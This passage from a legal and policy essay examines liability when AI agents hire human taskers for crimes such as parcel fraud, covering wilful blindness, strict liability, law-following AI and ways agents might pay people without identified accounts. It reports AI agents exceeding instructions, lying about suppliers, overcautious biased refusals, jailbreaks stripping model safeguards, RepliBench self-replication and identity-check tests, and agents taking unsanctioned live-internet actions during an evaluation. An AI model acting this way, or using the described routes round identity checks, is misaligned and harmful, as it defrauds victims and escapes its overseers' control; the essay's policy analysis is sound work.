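The difficult case is a misaligned agent with an honest principal. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent for cheap phones and it decides by itself to buy them with stolen card details. Krook says an accessory can be guilty even if the principal offender can't be. That is well established when the offender is missing or has a personal defence. But the accessory must have assisted a crime. The NSW Public Defenders' *Principles of Complicity*, an Australian guide for defence lawyers, lists the main offence first among the things the prosecution must prove, and English law is similar. Kim's lawyer could argue that no human had acted dishonestly when the agent placed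 the order, so there was no fraud for her to assist. Prosecutors would then look for an offence Kim had committed herself, such as stealing the phones or signing for them in a false name. No court seems to have decided this point.

Ines is in the opposite position, because she performs the act without a guilty mind. English law calls such a person an *innocent agent* (the phrase has nothing to do with AI agents). Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, and his wife, who had handed over the apple, was guilty of nothing. In the same way, the law treats the fraudster as if he had carried Ines's box to the post office himself. US federal law reaches this result through a rule about wilfully causing someone else to perform a criminal act.

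Krook concludes that responsibility shifts from the person who acts to the person who arranged the act. If an AI arranged the act and no human intended it, there is no person to whom responsibility can shift.

### Suspecting and not asking

Sam's case depends on *wilful blindness*, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one strongly suspects. The leading American definition comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings. It then paid a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it had copied the design.

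The Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The opinion, as quoted by 271 Patent Blog's *SCOTUS* (2011), describes someone who "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. National Law Review's *Actual Knowledge an Element of § 271(B) Inducement* reports that the Court also rejected the lower court's looser test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk.

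Global-Tech was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the same standard might apply in all federal criminal cases that involve knowledge.

Sam probably doesn't meet either requirement, so an American court would be unlikely to find him wilfully blind. A 30 per cent chance is hardly a high probability. Even if he had thought it was 90 per cent, he did nothing to avoid learning the truth except stay silent. The answer might change if the agent had offered to explain where the phones came from and Sam had told it not to. This gives taskers an odd incentive to keep quiet rather than admit that they would rather not know.

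English law is stricter about people who don't ask questions. Under *Johnson v Youden*, a court can infer that a defendant knew something if he shut his eyes to the obvious. Later judges have said that not asking for fear of the answer can count as knowledge, but merely failing to ask what a sensible person would have asked does not.

English prosecutors also have an easier route. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it is an offence to transfer the proceeds of a crime, or take them out of the country, if one knows *or suspects* what they are. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The courts have interpreted suspicion as thinking that there is a more than fanciful possibility, and Sam's 30 per cent is well above that. He has a defence if he reports his suspicion and gets official consent before he moves the phones. The main US federal money-laundering statute requires knowledge that the property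 came from crime, so the same suspicion puts Sam at much less legal risk in Chicago than in Manchester.

### Krook's twenty outcomes

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies the ordinary rules, mostly English ones, to five scenarios with four parties in each.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
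| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one outcome in which a party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party isn't liable. He concludes that criminal law has a serious gap. His table has only eight definite noes and eight conditional answers, plus three developers whose liability is rated "unlikely". His totals match the table only if two of those developers count as conditional and the third as not liable.

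These figures are counts of cells in a table and don't show how likely each case is. The only "yes" is for the criminal user, but most real crimes might involve such a user. Five of the nine "no" entries are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario under present law.

The tasker's column supports the case for liability better than the totals do. The answer is the same in every row because it depends on what the tasker knew, not on who gave the order. A court can often try Kim without first establishing whether the user was a criminal, a group or a stranger. If the order came from a misaligned agent, however, her lawyer can argue that there was no crime to assist.

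#### Problems with the authorities

Three of Krook's statements about English law need correcting. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a decision from the 1980s, to argue that a criminal user is responsible for a worse crime by the agent if the user foresaw it as possible. Hughes and Toulson rejected that rule in 2016, concluding that it rested on an incomplete and partly mistaken reading of earlier cases. A jury may still treat foresight as evidence of intent, but no longer as a substitute for it. If Kim realised that the fraudster might have a suspicious delivery driver beaten up and carried on receiving phones, the old rule could have made her guilty of the assault. Now the jury would have to be sure that she intended to help with it if the occasion arose.

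Krook's second mistake is to write that Cogan "was not charged" in the case of Cogan and Leak. Leak persuaded his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan was convicted of rape at trial, as Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak* reports. On appeal, Lawton, James and Bristow (1975), in *Regina v Cogan and Another*, held that Cogan's belief in her consent was an answer to the charge, even if it was unreasonable. They upheld Leak's conviction because he had used Cogan as a means to commit the crime.

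Krook's legal point still holds, since the man who arranged the act was guilty even though the man who performed it was not. But the correction matters for taskers because Cogan was cleared only after a trial, a conviction and an appeal, and Ines might have to go through the same before a court accepted that she was innocent. Parliament has since changed the law on rape to require that a belief in consent be reasonable, so a man in Cogan's position might well be guilty today.

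Krook also says that people who assist a crime without encouraging it aren't liable if the crime never takes place. He cites a Law Commission report from 2006, but Parliament changed the law the following year. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence, even if the crime never happens, by doing something capable of assisting it while either intending to assist it or believing both that someone will commit it and that the act will help. If Kim rents a mailbox for the phones and every stolen card is then declined, she may still be guilty. Hughes and Toulson note that the Act has a defence for people who acted reasonably in the circumstances as they believed them to be.

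Together, the corrections widen the gap slightly for users, who are no longer liable just because they foresaw a worse crime, and narrow it for taskers.

### A duty to take care

Krook expects courts to develop a duty of care for taskers. Anyone working for an AI agent would have to take reasonable care that it wasn't giving illegal orders, making errors or otherwise acting unlawfully. In his example, a tasker who accepted a huge transfer of money at an agent's request without checking would be negligent. He thinks the duty would become stricter as the risks of AI agents became better known.

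Carelessness normally leads to a claim for damages rather than a conviction. English criminal law punishes gross negligence that causes a death, but that offence has little relevance to stolen phones. English courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a bank that had refunded a cardholder might recover nothing from Sam. Few banks would sue somebody who earns $25 a parcel anyway. Without new legislation, this duty would be more useful against agents whose errands injure people than against fraud.

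How much care is reasonable? When he discusses developers, Krook cites a formula, which he says is debated, that treats conduct as negligent if

*P* × *L* > *B*

*P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. *B* was originally the burden of taking precautions, though Krook describes it as the usefulness of the activity. The original version is easier to apply to a tasker. Suppose one in a thousand boxes like Ines's contains a stolen phone worth $800. The expected loss is 80 cents a box. If checking the contents would take $3 worth of her time, she isn't negligent if she skips the check. For Sam, who has seen the labels, the expected loss is 30 per cent of $800, or $240, and asking a question would take him almost no time.

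Asking may also achieve almost nothing. If Sam asks the agent where the phones came from, it can invent a supplier, just as GPT-4 invented a disability. A duty would work better if it required taskers to refuse particular jobs, such as receiving parcels in other people's names, passing on money for a stranger or reading out a login code. Taskers can follow a rule like that without investigating anyone, and platforms could print it above every advert. Some honest clients would lose a service, but few of them need a stranger to receive parcels under several names.

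### Liability without knowledge

Krook also proposes strict liability for taskers for "common knowledge risks". Strict liability means that the prosecution or claimant doesn't have to prove intent, knowledge or carelessness. He gives this proposal little support. His section on taskers covers only knowledge and care, and his detailed discussion of strict liability is about developers and users whose agents resemble escaped dangerous animals.

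The proposal is also ambiguous. It could make taskers liable for risks that they should have recognised, which is a negligence standard. Or it could make them liable whenever a well-known type of fraud occurs, in which case Ines would be liable once enough people had heard of parcel-forwarding fraud, whether or not she should have recognised it.

Hughes and Toulson explain that an accessory must intend to help and must know the relevant facts, even when the main offence requires no guilty mind. To make taskers liable without that intent or knowledge, lawmakers would have to make the tasker's own conduct, such as forwarding goods obtained by fraud, an offence in itself.

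There are precedents for holding people liable for what they should have known. The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service's activities relating to the UK, if the person knows this or *ought reasonably to know* it, "having regard to other matters known to them". The maximum sentence is again 14 years. Suppose an AI agent pays someone to count the lorries leaving an air base each night, refuses to name its client and asks for the results in a code. The tasker may be guilty even if they sincerely believed it was traffic research. But the test depends on the facts the person actually knew, so the Act doesn't oblige them to investigate. Somebody who had seen only an ordinary advert for a traffic count would have a good defence.

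US civil sanctions go further, because the Treasury can penalise an American who deals with a sanctioned person without knowing it. The maximum penalty under the main statute is more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, but officials consider how much the violator knew, how sophisticated they are and how much harm they did, and may only send a warning letter. A prison sentence requires a wilful violation.

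| Standard | Existing example | Kim | Sam | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or wilful blindness | Accessory to fraud | Caught | Possibly caught in England, probably not in the US | Not caught |
| Suspicion | English money-laundering offences | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Ought to have known | UK national security offences | Caught | Probably caught | Not caught |
| No fault needed | US civil sanctions | Caught | Caught | Caught |

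The columns show whom each standard would catch if a legislature applied it to parcel fraud.

Sanctions law is a poor model for taskers. It works mainly through banks and other companies, which, unlike Ines, can buy screening software and spread the cost over millions of customers. Strict rules also encourage companies to refuse more people than the law requires. The Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary learned while registering with RentAHuman that its jobs weren't available in his country, although no one had looked at any particular transaction. If platforms had to share their taskers' strict liability, they might exclude new workers or whole neighbourhoods in the same way.

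English courts have been wary of convicting people who had no means of knowing about the offence. In *Sweet v Parsley*, a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in 1969. It held that courts should presume that Parliament requires a guilty mind for a serious offence unless the statute clearly shows otherwise. Parliament often creates offences that do not require one for businesses in fields such as food safety.

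### Deterrence and fairness

The argument for strict liability is that it makes everyone careful and removes the excuse of ignorance. Prosecutors can rarely prove what a tasker knew, and Kim can always claim that she knew no more than Ines did. Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to prove what either of them knew.

But it adds little deterrence where the tasker knows nothing. Suppose taskers pay a fixed $5,000 penalty whenever the police trace a stolen phone to them, and the police trace half of the phones. On the earlier figures, Ines faces an expected penalty of $2.50 a box. If she understood the risk, she might ask for $17.50 instead of $15 and carry on. If a phone were traced to her, she would lose her earnings from more than 300 boxes. Sam's expected penalty is $750 for a $25 job, which gives him a strong reason to stop, but a rule based on suspicion would already do that.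 These numbers are invented, and real taskers may not respond to penalties this way. Still, extending liability to taskers like Ines would probably do a lot of harm to a few innocent people and change little else.

For ordinary fraud, the English suspicion standard seems the best of the four, especially with its defence for people who report. An "ought to have known" standard is easier to justify when one errand could contribute to sabotage or espionage, because the possible harm is much greater and the standard still depends on facts the tasker had.

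Even a suspicion standard will fall hardest on people with little money. A tasker who is behind on the rent may find it hard to refuse a suspicious job, but poverty isn't a defence, and English law accepts duress only when someone faces a threat of death or serious injury. Somebody new to the country may also miss signs that would alarm a local. A jury is supposed to allow for this when it decides what the tasker actually suspected, but may find it hard to believe that anyone could be so trusting.

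Enforcement could make this worse. Krook warns that when the user is unknown, the police may have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the tasker responsible, because nobody else is available. This safeguard is attractive mainly because the tasker can be found, but that also makes it tempting to punish whoever is easiest to find. Prosecutors could reduce that danger by bringing lesser charges against people who kept their messages and helped trace the client, and by treating people like Ines as witnesses rather than charging them.

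If people who don't know what their task is for are exempt from liability, whoever hires them benefits from keeping them ignorant. The fraudster's agent made a mistake by telling Kim about the cards, which gave her a reason to refuse and something to tell the police. A more careful agent would have hired three people who, like Ines, didn't know what they were helping to do.

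## The case for acting elsewhere

Ines, who mailed a sealed box for $15 and suspected nothing, would bear part of the burden of the other controls too. She would have to prove her identity to get paid and might have to wait while a platform reviewed the job. Some critics think these burdens fall mostly on people like her and hardly affect criminals. Others would place the legal duties on whoever builds or runs the agent.

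### What the controls cost lawful people

A determined criminal can get past an identity check by paying a nominee, while an honest client may fail it because their papers are missing or don't scan properly. Suppose a check turns away half of all criminals and 2 per cent of honest clients. On a platform with 100 criminals and 100,000 honest clients, it would stop 50 criminals and exclude 2,000 honest people. Halving the error rate for honest clients would still exclude 20 of them for every criminal stopped. The numbers are invented, but the ratio will be poor wherever criminals are rare.

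Identity checks reduce privacy even for people who pass them. Someone whose agent pays strangers to collect a prescription and deliver papers to a divorce lawyer leaves a detailed record of their life. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in their bank's records, so investigators can often get them without a warrant. On public blockchains, anyone who can match a name to a wallet address can also see the address's other payments, which is partly why the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued against FinCEN's proposal on self-custodied wallets. CoinDesk's *Self-Hosted Bitcoin Wallets Become Front Line in Fight Over Crypto Regulations* (2020) described a "steady creep" of identity requirements that had by then reached such wallets.

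Better technology might reduce the conflict. In August 2025 the US Treasury asked for ideas on detecting crime involving digital assets. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, Coin Center warned about surveillance, and Coinbase asked the Treasury to accept zero-knowledge proofs as a way of verifying customers. Platforms would then not need to keep copies of passports. But for investigators to find a criminal client later, somebody must still be able to reveal the client's name, and honest clients have to trust whoever that is.

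The argument about anonymous speech applies mainly to disclosure rules. EFF objected to an early draft of California's bot law, SB 1001, which would have made platforms investigate accounts reported as bots. A person wrongly reported would have had to prove they were human, and the easiest proof is a name. The legislature dropped the duty to investigate, which is one reason the law is hard to enforce. The objection has little force against an AI label on a request to collect a package, since the label needn't name anyone. It has more force if an exile's AI agent hires someone to photograph a demonstration and the platform demands the exile's identity.

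Other people can't pass the checks at all. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. In the US, about 4 per cent of households had no bank account in 2023. A self-custodied wallet lets a tasker without ID or a bank account receive pay, although an exchange may ask for identity documents when they convert it into cash.

Low-income taskers also suffer most from false alarms. If a filter wrongly holds 1 per cent of harmless jobs, a tasker who does twenty a month has about an 18 per cent chance each month of at least one delayed payment. A shopkeeper might hardly notice a week's delay to $35, but a tasker who is behind on the rent would. Fixed costs similarly fall hardest on small developers. A $20,000 compliance bill comes to two cents per user for a company with a million users and $200 per user for a student with a hundred.

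Strict checks may also push agents towards payment systems with fewer checks. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Coinbase's chief executive expects agents to transact in crypto because they can't satisfy know-your-customer rules. Coinbase had built wallets for agents the month before, so it stands to gain if they do. An agent can't be a bank's customer, as he says, but its principal can. Still, self-custodied wallets are already on sale, and PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes one from OwlTing that lets AI assistants manage stablecoins. If honest shopkeepers move to such wallets to avoid paperwork, investigators will have fewer records to work with.

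The U.S. Treasury (2026) takes the opposite view, that new tools at regulated firms will deter criminals and help investigators. Both views could be right about different payments. The critics' case is strongest against identifying everyone who sends $40, and much weaker against checking a wallet used to hire hundreds of people.

### Agents that refuse

PYMNTS also quotes the technology chief of Mesh, a payments company, as saying that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for its actions. Some legal scholars would start earlier, with the agent's design. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its principal too much, like a drug smuggler who keeps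 to the speed limit.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, traces the proposal to the law of agency. A letting agent who forges a document for a landlord is liable for the forgery, even if the landlord ordered it. The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Developers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, because current models can read them. In hard cases the AI agent might predict how a court would rule, but it couldn't base that prediction on bribing the judge.

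In the parcel fraud, such an agent would refuse to buy phones with stolen card details, so it would never hire Kim, Sam or Ines. It could also refuse the three errands that track one person, even if they were meant for three different sites, because it would have planned them all. This advantage disappears if the stalker gives each errand to a separate agent, because each agent would have no more information than its tasker.

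Models now perform well on law exams, but this does not ensure that they will refuse to help with crimes. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Krook cites tests of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, whose researchers posed as people planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. The tests covered chatbots giving information rather than agents hiring people, but they show that safety training often failed.

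Obeying the law wouldn't prevent every harm either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. It is legal to ask one stranger when a building empties, and it may also be legal to ask a thousand. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. O'Keefe and colleagues provisionally treat an agent as breaking the law if a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking it.

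Too much caution causes problems of its own. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried about an agent that had learned to associate men with violent crime and refused a request from a man that it would have accepted from a woman. People also dislike perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as speed limits. An agent that refused every errand with any legal risk would burden lawful people much as a bad identity check does.

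#### Who would make developers do it?

The market may not favor agents that refuse illegal instructions, because every refusal makes an agent less useful to its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for AI henchmen, agents that will break the law for their principals. Some of that demand would come from ordinary people, many of whom might not mind an agent that broke minor rules. Criminals would have further reasons to prefer a henchman, since it wouldn't trade evidence for a lighter sentence, as a person like Kim might, and its owner could erase its memory.

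O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider legal duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. A developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law, and a user might be liable for knowingly employing one that doesn't. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that such an agent had induced them to sign. But liability after the event may not be enough, because violations are hard to detect, causation is hard to prove, and some companies have too little money to pay damages. In high-stakes settings, O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents to pass a test before deployment.

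In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call for verification before officials entrust AI agents with government power. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which advance requirements are justified for private agents, and they worry that an approval system could restrict innovation and personal liberty. As a minimum, they suggest that developers could disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. They think their case is strongest for government agents, so an agent that runs errands for a shopkeeper is well outside their main focus.

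### The keeper of a dangerous animal

Krook would hold the user strictly liable for harm done by an agent that escapes control, as the UK's Animals Act 1971 holds keepers liable for their animals. Krook's examples of a "dangerous" agent include one with no safeguards and one built on an open model that nobody has tested for misuse.

The analogy depends on which animal the agent resembles. Under the Act, a tiger's keeper is liable for the damage it does, whether or not they knew that this tiger was dangerous. A dog's keeper is normally liable only if they knew of the trait that made it dangerous. Krook conflates the two rules by requiring both a dangerous species and a keeper who knows of the danger. He concedes that a user whose agent had never misbehaved might escape liability. Under the tiger rule, a shopkeeper whose agent pays for a forged authorisation would be liable the first time it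 happened. That would close much of the gap for agents that exceed their instructions, but it would also apply the rule for dangerous species to every shopkeeper with an ordinary assistant.

Another useful feature of the Act, which Krook doesn't discuss, is that somebody who abandons an animal remains its keeper until another person takes it on. A similar rule would stop users from avoiding liability by abandoning a running agent, provided someone could find them. It would require them to pay compensation but wouldn't punish them.

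### Making the developer pay

A developer can spread losses across its customers, which Ines can't do. If a company has a million customers and its agents do $5,000 of damage in each of 100 cases a year, full compensation costs 50 cents per customer a year. The company can also fix the fault for everyone at once. These are strong reasons to prefer strict liability for developers over strict liability for taskers.

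Krook's own proposal is narrower. He would impose strict liability for "systemic" harms that threaten whole societies or their infrastructure, by analogy with chemical manufacturers that pollute waterways, so the theft of a phone wouldn't qualify. For other crimes he suggests a form of corporate liability based on an Australian doctrine that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. The High Court of Australia considered a college that had removed checks protecting students from unscrupulous recruiters in *Productivity Partners* (2024). By the same reasoning, a developer that removed an agent's refusals because customers complained might be responsible for what followed, even if no employee intended a crime.

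Developers can argue in their defence that a user who defeated their safeguards broke the chain of causation, though Krook would allow this only when the safeguards were good and the attack was sophisticated. Developers may also be insured. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that insurance against hacking doesn't seem to have improved security much, so an insured developer may pay its premium and change little.

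| Duty | Criminal principal | Agent exceeds instructions | Hijacked agent | Unreachable principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following design | Helps if the agent recognises the crime | Covers this well | Can refuse an illegal order from anyone | Helps while the design stays intact |
| Liability of the keeper | Adds compensation to existing criminal law | Covers this under a tiger rule | Makes the keeper pay for an outsider's act | Nobody to sue |
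| Liability of the developer | Helps if safeguards were poor | Covers this if liability is strict | Helps if defences against hijacking were poor | Helps if the developer is known |

### Models that anyone can change

Openly released models weaken every row of this table. Anyone can download one, run it without an account and retrain it. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200, after which it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in two tests. A developer can't recall copies that people already have. It also charges most users nothing, so it can't spread the cost of damages across them, and strict liability might end open releases by companies within the law's reach. Ending those releases would hurt the small developers whom the privacy critics want to protect.

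If the principal is also unreachable, the only party left to hold liable is the original developer, who may be abroad and may have had nothing to do with the changes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only certified agents. But older chips would remain in use, and somebody would have to decide which agents to certify.

Supporters of controls on payment and hiring reply that these controls don't depend on the model. A modified agent that would never refuse a crime may still need an account with a firm that checks customers, and a moderator may still review its job advert. The safeguards on commercial models can also fail. Krook describes how Chinese hackers got past those on Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and used it against about thirty targets, with a few successes. But Anthropic itself detected the campaign, which it could do because it hosted the model.

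The reply is weakest when an honest shopkeeper's agent goes too far and commits forgery, because the best place to stop the forgery is then inside the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the two approaches as compatible, since they also propose that government agents refuse to deal with agents lacking an ID that attests to good behaviour. The dispute is over where to direct limited money and public patience.

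Evidence from solved cases could help settle where to act. If most agents that hired people for crimes ran on commercial services, the obvious choice would be to act on their developers. If a large share were modified open models, there would be a stronger case for checks on payment and hiring. Researchers could also give commercial agents harmful projects made up of errands that look harmless individually, and count how many projects they refuse, first with the whole plan in one conversation and then with the errands divided among several agents. If the refusal rate stayed high when the errands were divided, that would be good evidence for designing agents to follow the law.

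A platform could test the privacy critics' claim by introducing identity checks in some cities before others, then comparing how many honest clients and taskers left with how many harmful jobs disappeared. If the harmful jobs merely moved to another site while the honest users stayed away, the critics would be right.

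## Can an agent pay people without an identified account?

The critics' complaint depends on how easily a criminal's agent can get round identity checks. Supporters of the checks assume that an agent needs an account to pay anyone, and that the account will lead to whoever is responsible. But an agent can already send $40 from one self-custodied wallet to another without an identified account. For larger or repeated payments, it will usually need an account somewhere, but that account may lead to the wrong person.

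The table sorts the possibilities into five types.

| Route | Check that fails | Check that still works | Trace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's own account | None, since the account is genuine | Spending limits and monitoring | The principal's name, guilty or not |
| Coins earned and spent in self-custodied wallets | None takes place | The tasker's exchange, and sometimes a freeze by the issuer | Public transfers, and the tasker's name if they sell the coins |
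| Vouchers or computing credit | Most customer-identity rules don't apply | The issuer can cancel unspent value | Records of sale and use |
| False or stolen identity | The check at account opening | Monitoring, and complaints from the real person | Documents, devices and payments under the wrong name |
| Nominee's account | None on paper, since the nominee is who they claim to be | Monitoring, and questioning the nominee | A real person who can talk |

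### The principal's own account

An agent working for a legitimate business has no need for an anonymous account, and payment companies are making it easier for such agents to make payments. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account, launched in September 2026, that lets AI agents move money within set permissions. Despite the title, the legal customer is presumably still the business.

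The identity check succeeds here but doesn't prevent much. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in agents that handle money. At the lowest level, the agent only gives advice. At the second, it makes types of payment that a human has approved in advance and asks about exceptions. A "delegated" agent, at the third level, pays for a wide range of things within set limits while a human checks periodically. A fully autonomous agent has only general goals and constraints. If a shopkeeper reviews a delegated agent's payments on Fridays, a forged authorisation that the agent buys on Monday could do harm for four days before the shopkeeper sees the payment.

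The shopkeeper will at least see the payment on Friday, which gives an honest person a better chance of noticing that something is wrong than any of the other routes. A criminal can also use their own account, betting that nobody will look into a $40 payment for an errand. In that case, the bank's records work as supporters hope only if somebody investigates.

### Coins that the agent earns

Coins in a self-custodied wallet often come from an exchange that knows who bought them. If an agent earns its coins instead, no purchase record links its wallet to a person. Suppose it sells translations for stablecoins and uses the coins to pay couriers. An investigator who traces the coins back from a courier reaches the agent's customers, some of whom may also be AI agents.

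Parts of this already exist. Mao and colleagues describe open-source software in which the AI model itself controls a wallet's keys. They also repeat a claim that agents on one platform had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or verification. Nobody has audited that figure, and it doesn't show that any agent earned enough to cover its running costs, let alone pay a courier.

The agent also has to find people who will accept cryptocurrency. In Mehta and Deshkumar's RentAHuman sample, only 13 of the 303 listings gave a price in cryptocurrency, while the other 290 used dollars or euros. This suggests that most clients expected workers to think in ordinary money. It doesn't show how workers were paid, since the site was asking them to connect a cryptocurrency wallet at the time.

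If only one tasker in five accepts coins, a hundred requests reach only about twenty people who would take the payment. On the earlier assumption that 2 per cent of people say yes, the agent's chance of finding a helper falls from 87 per cent to about 33 per cent. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real share will rise if coins become easier to spend. For now, a courier who needs to pay the rent will probably have to sell the coins at an exchange, which identifies the courier but not necessarily the client.

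### Vouchers and computing credit

Customer-identity rules apply to money and to things that work much like it. US rules exempt many low-value gift cards that only one retailer accepts, and the international standards exclude loyalty points that their holders can't sell. An agent could pay a courier with a $40 shop voucher, and the courier could spend it without using an exchange or a bank.

Strangers already pay each other this way on a large scale. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $217 million in reported losses to fraud paid through gift cards in 2023. The figure shows that criminals value gift cards, but because it counts payments from fraud victims, it doesn't show how many people would accept them for work.

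The agent still has to pay for the voucher. If it uses a card, the sale can be traced to the cardholder. If it uses cryptocurrency, the voucher mainly makes the courier harder to find, because the courier doesn't have to go to an exchange. The retailer can cancel an unspent voucher, but it would need to hear about the problem within hours.

Computing credit is less useful for hiring strangers because it is worth almost nothing to most couriers, though it is worth a lot to a programmer who rents servers. The programmer probably has an account with the server company, usually with a payment card attached, so the credit may leave a better record than the shop voucher does.

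### False and stolen identities

An agent that needs a bank account could try to open one under an identity that isn't its principal's. FinCEN warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, including altered or wholly generated identity documents. FinCEN's broadest count covers 2021, when about 1.6 million of the suspicious-activity reports that firms filed, or 42 per cent, related to identity and involved $212 billion. That count includes ordinary impersonation and stolen passwords, and it predates cheap image generators, so it is a poor guide to how many false documents get through.

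A stolen identity will match official records, but unlike an invented one, it belongs to a real person who may eventually notice its use. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes a North Korean who worked for American companies as "Andrew M.", using the name of an actual American. US tax and social security records listed most or all of the pay, more than $250,000, under the real man's name, which could have left him with an unexpected tax bill.

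Identities are also available in bulk. According to the Justice Department, a Ukrainian broker managed as many as 871 of them. He gave his foreign clients access to the US financial system through money transmitters, so they didn't have to open a bank account in person. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that his clients got jobs at 40 US companies. The broker received five years in prison and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

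#### Can an agent pass the check by itself?

The people in those cases did the deceiving themselves. The best evidence on whether an AI agent could do it alone comes from RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to track whether models could copy themselves across the internet. One task is to pass the know-your-customer checks that guard financial services. In the original paper, from April 2025, five leading models struggled with these checks but managed many other parts of self-replication.

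AISI later reported rapid progress on RepliBench as a whole. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. These figures don't show how often models pass identity checks, because AISI published no separate score for those and the 11 evaluations also cover tasks such as obtaining a model's files and keeping a copy running.

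AISI still thought that a model was unlikely to replicate itself in the real world, because it would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model that managed each of four steps 60 per cent of the time, for example, would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. This is less reassuring about payments, because an agent needs money and perhaps an account to hire a courier, but can ignore the later steps. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power.

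These were simplified tests in controlled settings, and a real bank may notice things that a mock one doesn't. On the other hand, the models tested are now more than a year old. Tests have also proved less contained than they seemed. AISI disclosed that in July 2026, agents in one of its cyber-security evaluations took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. That evaluation did not involve opening bank accounts, so it doesn't fill the gap in the evidence. Somebody should repeat the identity-check task with current models and publish that score separately.

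Commercial models may refuse to help forge a passport, but AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's refusals on many kinds of request.

### People who lend their names

A criminal who uses a nominee doesn't need a forged passport, because the nominee has a real one. The most detailed public evidence on nominees comes from North Korea's remote-worker schemes. The government has thousands of people working online for foreign companies under other people's names, and it keeps an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of their earnings. The workers depend on helpers in the United States who receive the company laptop, connect it to the internet at a plausible address and sometimes handle the money.

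The security firm CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), says these helpers solve "physical, financial, and legal" problems. An AI agent has much the same problems because it has no address, can't be a bank's customer, and has no identity papers.

Some helpers received very little money. Three men in Georgia pleaded guilty in November 2025 to lending their identities to foreign workers and keeping the laptops at home, the Justice Department announced. They also helped the workers pass the employers' vetting, and two of them took drug tests on the workers' behalf. One of those two, a serving soldier, made at least $51,397, while the other two men made at least $4,500 and $3,450. Together the three received about 5 per cent of the $1.28 million the companies paid in salaries.

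Some helpers also provided bank accounts. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes two men in New Jersey who set up companies with no staff or business and opened accounts for them. The accounts received millions of dollars from more than 100 employers.

| Helpers | What they provided | Period in the case | Pay |
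|---|---|---|---|
| Three men in Georgia | Their own identities and homes | September 2019 to November 2022 | At least $3,450, $4,500 and $51,397 |
| A man in Nashville | His home | July 2022 to August 2023 | $15,100 |
| A man with a staffing company | Homes and the company's name | June 2020 to August 2024 | $89,000 |
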